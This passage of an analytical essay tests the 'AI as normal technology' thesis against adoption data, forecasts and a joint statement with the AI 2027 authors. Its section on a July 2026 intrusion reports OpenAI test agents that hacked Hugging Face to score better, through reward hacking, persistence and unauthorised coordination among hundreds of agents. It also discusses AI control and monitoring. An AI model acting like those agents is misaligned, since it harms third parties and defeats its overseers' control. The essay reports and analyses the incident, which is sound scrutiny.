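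The entrepreneur Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, thinks the model tilts the odds towards attackers, and asks how long that will last. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their May 2026 essay that AI might "once again upset the offense-defense balance". They recall that in the early years of internet worms, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, before defenders caught up. A temporary shift like that wouldn't meet Narayanan's condition, which describes a balance that worsens as models improve. But neither he nor Kapoor has said how long a shift can last and still count as temporary, so a supporter of the thesis could call any shift temporary.

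Anthropic's handling of Mythos could provide a test. The company first gave the model only to 12 launch partners and about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Kapoor and Narayanan say that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Once a freely available model can find the same flaws as Mythos, anybody with access to the records could count how many of those flaws are still unrepaired on computers in use. If the number were small, and stayed small after the next two generations of models, defenders would be keeping up. If it grew with each generation despite the head start, the first condition would be met.

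### The July intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, quotes the company as saying that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end". A few days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills, with their usual tendency to refuse such work reduced, and they had attacked a real company to try to do better on the test. According to Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, more than 1,200 agents were involved and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

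It is hard to tell from the incident whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The attackers got in, but the defenders then caught them with AI's help. AI and Academia's *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that language models sorting through its security data first flagged the break-in. Other AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened. The two sides also had unequal tools. OpenAI's agents included an unreleased model, while Platformer reports that Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models for its defence because of restrictions on their security work, and turned to open Chinese ones.

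Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated that last detail in April 2025, when they warned that if companies made models useless for security tasks, defenders would lose access to them while determined attackers would find other tools. The first part of this happened at Hugging Face. The second part fits the case less well, since the attackers' tools came from the same company whose products refused to help. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, adds that attackers can also use open models and strip out their safeguards, and he finds the net effect hard to assess. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says more generally in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that the capability that breaks into systems can also harden them.

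The incident is a bigger problem for another part of the thesis. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarised the core claim as "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." At Hugging Face the harm occurred during testing and came partly from a model that no customer had ever used. A defender could reply that an agent able to reach the internet has been deployed, whatever its owner calls it. But companies test models throughout development, so if testing counts as deployment, very little is left to count as development. The intrusion shows that the September summary was too strong, though one such case doesn't refute the more careful claim in the April 2025 essay that risks arise "primarily" from deployment.

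The April essay also argued that a system that took its instructions too literally would show this in minor tasks, and that bad behaviour "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign". Olson writes that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them, and Platformer writes that the company didn't notice the attack for several days. The essay was describing how organisations come to trust AI with consequential decisions, not a security test. Still, its argument relies on organisations noticing trouble and stopping, and OpenAI did neither in time.

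Cotra's main worry about AI-assisted defence was that AI systems might coordinate against human control, so that people couldn't rely on some of them to keep others in check. Hundreds of agents did coordinate in July. Olson objects to accounts that describe this as a conspiracy or a civilisation, since OpenAI's own investigation explains it by reward hacking (getting a good score by means the developers didn't intend), persistence and unauthorised communication. But Cotra's worry depends only on which side the agents worked for, not on what they felt. The cooperating agents were all OpenAI's and had the same test to pass, and the AI systems that Hugging Face used against them worked as intended. So the incident shows that agents can coordinate, but it didn't defeat the defence that Narayanan relies on.

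### How the authors responded

Narayanan and Kapoor gave their fullest answer in September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that people in AI safety mostly saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, while security practitioners mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. They look for a position between the two.

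It treats the July intrusion largely as a security failure. OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and the authors think existing methods would have prevented the attack. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security practices to AI. They write that controlling agents "is not a solved problem", and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in doing so. They want research into better methods, practical tools based on existing ones, and changes inside companies so that staff use them.

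A year earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had said that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and required no scientific breakthrough. The second claim can still hold, since research can succeed without a breakthrough. The first is hard to reconcile with the new essay, which is "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if the right investments and policies are in place. The essay devotes one of its three parts to explaining how new evidence has changed its authors' views on AI safety.

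The authors treated the incidents as evidence against their confidence about control, but not against the thesis as a whole. They also used them to support their policy advice that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that standards for how companies govern themselves are a key way to "pace the frontier". It is reasonable to draw both lessons from one event, but the advice would have looked good either way. If control had turned out to be easy, they could have said that ordinary security measures work, and now that it looks harder, they can say that companies should invest more in those measures.

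The revised claim is more believable than the old one but also harder to refute. If agents keep escaping, a defender of the thesis can say that companies didn't invest enough, and the essay's summary doesn't specify how much would be enough. One of the essay's claims can be tested cleanly, though. If known methods would have prevented the July intrusion, a company that has adopted them shouldn't suffer a similar one. If an independent auditor had confirmed beforehand that the methods were in place, a serious escape from that company would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, and they couldn't blame negligence.

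### The trial with novices

For the second condition, a real trial can be compared with Cotra's imaginary one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted practical tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus.

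Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, too few to tell much about which group did better. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

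This result falls far short of high-school students making smallpox, and it fits the argument in Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay that hands-on skill, equipment and materials limit bioweapons more than information does. But the trial isn't reassurance about the present, because participants used the models available in summer 2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

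A worse result wouldn't automatically lead Narayanan to support a pause, because he also requires that pausing deny attackers the capability. In April 2025 he left open whether it would. The May 2026 essay's claim that open models are only months behind comes close to implying that it never will, in which case no trial result, however frightening, could satisfy his condition. The condition might still be met, because the same essay also says that giving defenders a little more time before a release could tilt the balance in their favour. If a few months are worth having in computer security, they might be worth having against a pathogen, and "some version of a pause" could mean a delay of that length while suppliers tightened their screening. Narayanan hasn't said whether such a delay would meet his condition.

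## How fast adoption would have to be to refute the thesis

Attackers can use AI without waiting for an institution to reorganise, but Narayanan and Kapoor think almost everyone else has to wait, and their economic predictions depend on this. They wrote in the Knight Institute essay that diffusion "occurs over decades, not years". Their forecasting prediction could fail without undermining most of the thesis, but little of it would survive if AI remade ordinary work within a few years. The obvious way to test the thesis is to ask how much adoption, by when, would refute it.

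### The same figures, read twice

The argument over adoption began with a survey finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most of these people used AI rarely, so it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding estimate of the gain in labour productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, is a quarter of that share, so it in effect assumes that people get a quarter more done in an hour with AI. A PC also cost far more than a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC did, depending on how one measures it.

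Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes instead that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. It notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects this comparison because a social network is of little use until your friends join, and Netflix required a subscription, so neither could grow as fast as a chatbot that is useful on the first day. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work, and ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users.

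The dispute about doctors is more revealing, because the two sides seem to describe the same behaviour. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Alexander, a doctor, finds this plausible because he and other doctors he knows often type in a treatment plan and ask the model whether they have missed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but partly for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

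The surveys presumably asked different questions. But the two sides also disagree about the second opinions. Alexander's team sees them as a deep and intimate use of AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor see them as a sensible way to catch errors that leaves the decision with the doctor. Another survey of how many doctors seek them wouldn't resolve this disagreement. The AI Futures Project's figure for the legal profession, where AI use rose from 19% to 79% in a year, has the same problem, because it doesn't show whether a typical user drafts every brief with AI or summarises an occasional email.

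Narayanan and Kapoor give too much weight to the finding that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a "thinking" model on a given day. They present it as a clear case of a capability that was available to everyone but that hardly anyone used. But use jumped once GPT-5 chose the model for people. If people had needed years to change their habits, a product change couldn't have raised use so fast. This suggests that at least some barriers to diffusion are product flaws that a company can fix quickly.

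### Whether any figure could be set aside

The September guide sums up the authors' position as "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. A critic may suspect that this lets them dismiss any adoption figure. If many people use AI, the authors can ask how many hours they spend on it. If people spend many hours on it, the authors can ask whether the work is important, and then whether anyone produces more as a result. Each question is reasonable, but if there is always another one to ask, no survey could count against the thesis.

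In April 2025, before most of the evidence came in, "AI as Normal Technology" already held that "adoption is about software use, not availability". It recommended that anyone measuring adoption record how intensively people use AI, whether it assists or replaces them, and how much is at stake. The essay makes this distinction partly to explain away the 40% figure, which was already known, but the idea is older than generative AI, as Paul David's history of electrification shows.

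In his 2025 slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan paired each stage of the process with a way to measure it. Benchmarks measure capabilities, trials with professionals measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the last stage, in which organisations adapt. Since no stage follows that one, he can't dismiss a jump in the economic indicators as mere deployment.

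He didn't say how big a jump, though, and other slides make the criterion harder to apply. In one, he predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now, and notes that the internet had only small effects on productivity. On that analogy, nearly everyone could use AI all day without contradicting the thesis, as long as adoption took a few decades. Narayanan sums up the future of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same", which is vague enough to support his critics' charge.

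In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor promised an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion, where numbers would naturally have appeared. It isn't in the list of their most important essays in *At a glance*, which they have kept current to August 2026. The nearest thing to a date comes from a July 2026 keynote. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the barriers to economically transformative AI would come down gradually "over the next couple of decades", and that the final stage of adaptation had hardly begun. That would mean roughly the mid-2040s, which is more definite than "decades", though he seems to have said it in passing.

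### The aggressive adopters

Alexander and his colleagues object more fundamentally to watching the average user. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project replies that these institutions are the most conservative adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking permission. Some government archives still resist computers, but the project thinks it matters more that the head of government won office by using Twitter well.

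They also deny that hours of use measure importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Their boldest example is the American tariffs of April 2025. The rates followed a formula that made little economic sense but matched the answers people got from four popular AI models. The government denies having used AI. If an official did get the formula from a chatbot, a single session changed world trade without affecting any adoption statistic.

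I think this objection is correct, so hours alone can't be the test. It also bears on the April essay's prediction that slow diffusion will remain the norm where the consequences are serious. Because that prediction is about the norm, one disputed case can't refute it, but a dozen documented cases would start to.

The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step the scenario places in late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a contract is only deployment.

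The effect of a few adopters on the economy depends on their share of it. If firms producing 2% of a country's output quadrupled their production with the same staff, total output would rise by only 6%. For a bigger effect, those firms would have to win their rivals' customers or sell something that changes everyone else's work too.

The AI Futures Project relies on the second route, because it expects superintelligence to remove the obstacles elsewhere. If so, we can learn very little from low average adoption until quite late, and slow uptake can't count against the project's forecast any more than a new model can count against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. But the project weakens its case by citing surveys of ordinary doctors and lawyers to show that AI is spreading fast, and then saying that ordinary users aren't what matters.

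### Adoption and output in 2026

Early in the year, adoption looked slow. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* reported that 80% of firms in a National Bureau of Economic Research survey saw no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees told Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as in the previous quarter. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the uptake "surprisingly slow".

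In August McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* uses payment records instead of asking managers. In September, 55.9% of the businesses that use Ramp's financial services paid for AI. Growth in new customers had slowed so much that the author thinks the market is near the top of its adoption curve, and that further growth will have to come from heavier use. Only 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and those firms spent $9,568 per employee in September, which fits Alexander's picture of a few aggressive adopters. That was slightly less than in July, but it doesn't mean they used AI less, because prices fell while the volume of use rose.

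Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, could still ignore the technology altogether while away for his wedding. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026), he calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) finds the adoption of generative AI so normal as to be boring. These are only impressions, but they fit the normal-technology thesis better than they fit *AI 2027*, in which AI is already taking some jobs by late 2026.

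#### Software as the leading case

Software engineering is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because few regulations protect it and they concede that it has adopted AI exceptionally quickly. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), they cite "Writing Code vs. Shipping Code", a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found that with AI agents, developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but released only 30% more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, but reports that coding activity rose by up to 180%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. The size of the coding gain depends heavily on what is counted, but by either measure most of it doesn't reach users.

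Narayanan and Kapoor explain this with a "sandwich" of three layers. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver the software, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. AI speeds up only the middle layer. Narayanan puts coding at perhaps a third of the work, so by Amdahl's law even instant coding would let a team produce at most 1.5 times as much. A 30% rise in releases is well below that 50% limit.

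Other studies put the share of time that developers spend coding at anywhere from 9% to 61%, which limits the overall speedup from faster coding alone to a factor between 1.1 and 2.6. These limits make the sandwich testable, because if developers tripled their releases with no loss of quality and no extra staff, AI would have to be speeding up the deciding and delivering as well. According to the essay, better capabilities alone can't overcome the resistance of those two layers.

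The evidence on jobs supports the thesis less than its proponents suggest. They point out that New York asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff, and that by late May only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But they also say that AI reduces employment through slower hiring, not layoffs, so we would expect few ticked boxes whether or not AI was reducing employment. A study by Federal Reserve economists is more informative. It finds that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that makes the workforce roughly 9% smaller than it would have been. The study leaves out the self-employed, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, it measures a change in an economic indicator within a few years of ChatGPT's release.

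### Extrapolating the Census figures

The broadest American measure of business adoption is a Census Bureau survey. It shows the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Forecasting from these figures requires an assumption about the shape of the adoption curve.

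The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly at first, speeds up, then levels off as fewer non-users remain. If *p* is the share of firms using AI, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and on a logistic curve they rise by the same amount every year. They rose from −1.52 at 18% to −1.27 at 22% in eight months, an increase of 0.25, or 0.38 a year. At 90% the log-odds are 2.20, which is 3.46 above the present level. At that rate, firms would reach 90% in about nine years, around 2035.

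This date is much less certain than it looks, partly because the published figures are rounded. If the true figures were 18.4% and 21.6%, adoption would take nearly 12 years to reach 90%. If they were 17.6% and 22.4%, it would take less than 8. The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 60% ever will, the same two figures imply faster growth now, but adoption would level off well below 90%.

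The same formula gives quite different dates for other measures.

| Measure | Change | Rise in log-odds per year | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI (Census) | 18% to 22% in 8 months | 0.38 | 9 |
| Large companies scaling agents (McKinsey) | 27% to 40% in a year | 0.59 | 4 |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | 54.9% to 55.9% in 2 months | 0.25 | 8 |
| Firms reporting any effect on earnings (McKinsey) | 37% both years | 0 | never |

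Ramp's customers are about 34 percentage points ahead of American firms overall, but they would reach 90% only about a year earlier because their growth has already slowed. If other firms slow down in the same way, the Census curve will take more than nine years to reach 90%. People can quote the second row to show that adoption is fast or the last row to show that it is slow.

None of the first three rows measures depth of use. A firm counts as a user whether one clerk drafts letters with AI or the whole accounts department relies on it. Hours of work that involve AI are a better guide, though we know less about them. Suppose AI's share of work hours grows at the Census speed from its level in August 2024, which is uncertain. AI would play a part in half of all work hours by 2033 if that level was 3.5%, but not until 2038 if it was 0.5%.

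Nine years to near-universal use, with deep use coming some years later, would be faster than electricity but still fairly gradual. In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that instant deployment has "probably made diffusion slightly faster", since people no longer have to wait for prices to fall or for a connection to arrive. A threshold would have to specify how much faster still counts as "slightly".

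### Thresholds that would count against the thesis

The following thresholds are only a proposal, and neither camp has endorsed them. The deadline for meeting them is the end of 2030, eight years after ChatGPT came out. By comparison, the factories Paul David studied took nearly 40 years to benefit from electricity. If AI adoption passed these thresholds by the deadline, it would be hard to say that it had taken decades.

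| | Threshold for the end of 2030 | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Workers use AI in at least half of all work hours | 0.5% to 3.5% in August 2024 |
| Output | Output per hour grows at least 2 percentage points a year faster in 2026–2030 than in the previous 20 years | Most firms reported no effect in early 2026 |
| Reorganised work | A quarter of large firms outside the technology industry have let AI agents run a high-stakes process for a year, with people handling only the exceptions | Hardly begun, according to Narayanan |

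To reach the threshold for hours, AI use would have to spread 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as the Census figure, depending on the starting point. Reaching it would show that Narayanan was wrong about how long adoption takes, but it wouldn't refute the thesis by itself, because he expects AI to mediate most knowledge work eventually and thinks it could do so without raising productivity much.

The threshold for output is the most important. An extra 2 points a year for five years comes to about 10%, close to the 12.5% gain expected if AI assisted with half of all hours and still made each of those hours a quarter more productive. If hours passed the threshold and output didn't, the most likely explanation would be Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks, and they would deserve credit for it. Economists would also need to check that productivity had risen most in the industries that use AI most, because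 other causes could produce a boom. Measuring output would also capture the effects of Alexander's aggressive adopters, who could transform an economy while the average worker barely used AI, but it would miss cases such as an official using a chatbot to set a tariff.

The last threshold is based on Narayanan's claim in the July keynote that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without supervision. A process such as approving insurance claims or paying suppliers would require all three. Managers tend to exaggerate how much they have automated, so auditors could confirm that people were seeing only the exceptions.

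If the economy passed the thresholds for output and reorganised work by 2030, I think the prediction of slow change would be refuted, whatever happened to hours. If it passed none of the thresholds, that would be considerable evidence for the thesis against the original schedule of *AI 2027*, and weaker evidence against forecasters who now expect superintelligence in the 2030s. It would be no evidence that AI is "normal" in any other sense. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to inferring from gradual effects that the technology is continuous with earlier ones.

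Better data would help, and Narayanan agrees. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he says the evidence has major gaps because people put too much effort into measuring capabilities and too little into measuring what happens afterwards.

The thresholds would be of little use if a defender could excuse a failure later, and two excuses are already available. The first comes from the keynote, where Narayanan says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement. But in April 2025 the argument for slow effects was supposed to hold however fast AI methods improved. He also argues that self-improvement wouldn't suddenly put people out of work, so he probably doesn't want the exemption, but it would be safer to rule it out by applying the thresholds whatever happens inside AI labs. The second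 excuse is that people chose to adopt AI quickly. The thesis says firms can't do that, so it shouldn't be excused if they do it because it's profitable. A government order to adopt AI, as might happen in a war, would be a fair exception if both sides had agreed to it beforehand.

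## The joint statement of November 2025 and the search for shared indicators

Neither camp has endorsed the adoption thresholds above, but both have agreed to one sentence on what would defeat the normal-technology thesis. In a joint statement published in Asterisk on 12 November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI in the next decade, then "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, brought the group together and wrote the first draft from conversations with them, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

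This is the clearest failure condition Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted. It also comes close to giving the date the forecasters had asked for, since a decade from the statement ends in November 2035.

The "and/or" leaves a little room to defend the framework. A defender in 2034 could say that it had described AI correctly until 2033 and then stopped applying, as Newton's mechanics stops applying inside an atom. That would be a fair defence of the framework as a description of earlier AI. It wouldn't save the prediction that large effects take decades, because the framework would have stopped applying within ten years.

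### What would count as strong AGI

The signatories use "humans in the cloud" as shorthand for strong AGI. To qualify, AI systems must learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. They must also do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply.

Strong AGI is a very high bar. Suppose that by 2033 AI does office work as well as the average employee, though not as well as the best ones. Half of all office jobs might disappear, and Narayanan and Kapoor would plainly have been wrong about the pace, even though nobody had built strong AGI. Under the joint statement, strong AGI is only one of the ways the thesis could fail. A defender who treated it as the only way would be weakening the prediction of April 2025 without acknowledging it.

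The word "deployed" causes another difficulty. A company that built strong AGI in 2031 and used it only for its own research has arguably not deployed it, and *AI 2027* warns of roughly this situation. But elsewhere in the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think nobody will develop strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by scaling up language models, because building it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. Strong AGI developed in a laboratory would therefore contradict them even if it were never deployed.

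This rests on their view that any kind of AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. For example, an AI accountant might handle everything at a firm that keeps digital records and whose bank lets software make payments, but get stuck at the firm next door, which has paper receipts and a bank that insists on phone calls. On this view, the same system is closer to being AGI at the first firm than at the second, and AGI could come about through changes in the world as well as in the models.

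The view is reasonable, but it means that no laboratory test could show that the condition had been met. However high the scores, a defender could answer that the environment wasn't ready. The only decisive evidence would be AI doing nearly everything in real workplaces. Apart from setting a deadline, the condition then amounts to little more than the claim that people who predicted slow change will have been wrong if change is fast.

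The joint-property view does remove one apparent contradiction. In the subtitle of their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor denied that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Six months later they agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, things "would not be normal at all". They can hold both positions because strong AGI, as they understand it, includes both a system's capability and a world that has already adapted to that system.

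They also exempted a more gradual route to strong AGI, on which their framework might remain helpful, although they consider the end of that route too distant to foresee or plan for. "Gradual" has to mean slow here, because *AI 2027* also expects continuous progress. If it meant only "without a sudden jump", a defender could excuse strong AGI in 2034 because each year's agents had been somewhat better than the last. The natural reading is that the exemption covers only strong AGI that arrives after the decade.

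### Who could declare the condition met

Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated an earlier argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people won't necessarily know whether AGI has been built "even post facto", partly because the idea is so imprecise. A critic could conclude from this that the failure condition is worthless, since its authors could accept it and deny for ever that anyone had met it.

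That goes too far under the strong definition, because nobody would overlook systems in everyday use that did virtually everything better than the best people. Partial cases are harder. Narayanan's July 2026 keynote shows how they might arise. He separated recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of them implies any of the others. He even agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy once society has removed the barriers to using them.

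The joint statement's definition conflates several of these. An AI system of 2034 might do almost all professional work faster and cheaper than people and still lack the creativity of a top scientist. It is unclear whether "virtually everything" includes the scientist's work.

There is no obvious judge of whether strong AGI exists. AI companies have commercial reasons to announce it early, benchmark designers measure something narrower, and Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all have reputations at stake. The two camps could now choose a panel and agree on its task. The panel might pick 100 occupations at random from those that people can do remotely, and ask an employer in each to give an AI system the access a new remote employee would get. After six months, each employer would compare the system with one of its best employees. If the system did at least as well for less money in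 95 of the 100 occupations, the panel would declare that strong AGI existed. Employers who kept the system on would show that it had been deployed.

With 95 successes, the true share of such occupations would probably lie between 89% and 98%, which seems close enough to "virtually everything". Nobody would have to decide in advance whether the scientist counts.

### The fifty-year expectation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years, which gives this prediction a much later deadline, 2075. Strong AGI would refute it at any time before then, because strong AGI is by definition at least as good as top humans at virtually everything. If gradual progress led to strong AGI in 2050, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the jobs but could still say, with some justification, that their framework had correctly described the path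 to it.

Their expectation doesn't specify how many jobs count as "many" or whether the humans may use AI. The second omission matters because they normally count people's tools as part of human ability. If the humans may use AI, the claim is only that people working with AI will outperform AI working alone.

Employment figures won't settle the question either. Narayanan pointed out in the keynote that the number of human translators has stayed more or less stable, even though machine translation was almost at human parity nearly a decade ago. This supports his view that jobs can survive automation, but it also means that people keeping their jobs is no evidence that they outperform machines. Anyone checking the claim in 2040 will need to compare the work of people and machines directly.

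The statement allows for AI doing a large share of cognitive work, so that outcome wouldn't refute the expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks in the sense that the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones. Machines now do far more physical work than people do. Because this comparison is about the quantity of work, AI could do 99% of the world's thinking by that measure and still leave many jobs that people do better.

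### Normal until strong AGI

The *AI 2027* team made an equally important concession in the Asterisk statement, broadly agreeing that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, they agree, people whose tasks are automated will probably be able to switch to other tasks. When AI automates part of AI research, something else will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. Industries will hand over work slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them.

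The *AI 2027* side qualifies this in a footnote. It expects a transition, and thinks AI may stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI if it takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs.

With this concession, slow adoption before strong AGI can't count against their view. The statement also gives them no failure condition comparable to the one Narayanan and Kapoor accepted. They say only that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade, and such a forecast can turn out wrong without having been unreasonable.

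In July 2025 three of the signatories, Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini, attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants tried to find near-term points on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Their predictions for the next few years mostly overlapped, although they disagreed wildly about the distant future.

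The overlap is smaller than it looks, though. All the signatories think that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 will probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things. But *AI 2027* agrees "only barely". Someone who puts the chance of this at 60% and someone who puts it at 98% both think it probable, but they still disagree quite a lot.

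Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong AGI has a 35% chance of arriving by early 2029 and a 60% chance by the end of 2035 if the fast view is right, and chances of 2% and 5% if the normal view is right. A reader who starts out thinking the two views equally likely, and sees no strong AGI, would give the normal view about 60% in early 2029 and 70% at the end of 2035. If strong AGI had arrived by either date, she would give the fast view more than 90%. So the two views can be tested, but if strong AGI had not arrived by the end of 2035, she would still give the fast view about a 30% chance of being right.

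The first shared prediction to face contrary evidence may be that AI systems in early 2029 won't be able to discover new science independently. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, but allowed that there might be a few counterexamples in narrow areas, such as the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If a solved Erdős problem counts as new science and the AI solved it without help, all the signatories were wrong. That would embarrass Narayanan and Kapoor more than the forecasters, who had been less sure of the prediction.

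#### Why late evidence is a problem for policy

Governments can't wait until 2035 to find out which view is right. This problem came up in April 2025 when Cotra and Narayanan discussed freely downloadable models. Cotra imagined that a trial in 2027 might show AI to be dangerous, and that people would then wish governments had restricted such models in 2025. Narayanan answered that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they responded heavy-handedly to speculative risks. He thought people who want intervention should propose "some continuous measure we can observe", tied to the real world.

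That request is sensible, but if the two views predict nearly the same events until shortly before strong AGI, few public measures will change early enough to justify action. The request would then favour waiting, the policy that suits the normal-technology view. Evidence from inside AI companies might come sooner, and Narayanan supports making companies disclose it.

The signatories partly dealt with the problem by looking for policies that make sense on either view. They want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during training and at the end of it, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. They also agree that current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that governments should watch for AI improving rapidly in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such improvement dangerous, although they doubt it would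 lead to superintelligence. These points of agreement give governments no guidance where the two views imply different policies.

### Judging whole worldviews

One way to look for earlier evidence is to test whole worldviews against many indicators, with people judging the fit, as Narayanan has proposed. He told Cotra that he preferred this to forecasting questions, which are very narrow because they need a clear yes or no.

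This prevents a single odd result from deciding the matter, but judges from each camp could interpret the results to fit what they already believe. They could limit this bias by writing down beforehand how likely each result would be if each view were correct. The probabilities below are invented and are for results by the end of 2028.

| Indicator | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the normal view | Result | Likelihood ratio for the fast view |
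|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saturates the leading benchmarks of 2025 | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes | 1.13 |
| An assistant books travel as reliably as an agent | 0.5 | 0.2 | no | 0.63 |
| An AI company lets AI run most of its purchasing | 0.4 | 0.1 | yes | 4 |
| Productivity growth doubles | 0.2 | 0.05 | no | 0.84 |

Two results are yes and two are no, so without the probabilities each camp could claim to have won. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 2.4. A reader who started at even odds would now give the fast view a probability of about 70%, almost entirely because of the purchasing result.

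Human judgement would still be needed. The multiplication assumes that, on either view, each result is independent of the others, but a company with an AI system good enough to run its purchasing probably has one that can book a flight. Judges would have to correct for that, and for events that nobody had put on the list, like the intrusion at Hugging Face. They shouldn't choose the indicators or the probabilities after seeing the results, but Narayanan's proposal has no safeguard against this.

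### From a leaderboard to open-ended trials

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) began as a way to run many agents on many benchmarks under the same conditions and record the cost of each run. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn it into an early-warning system.

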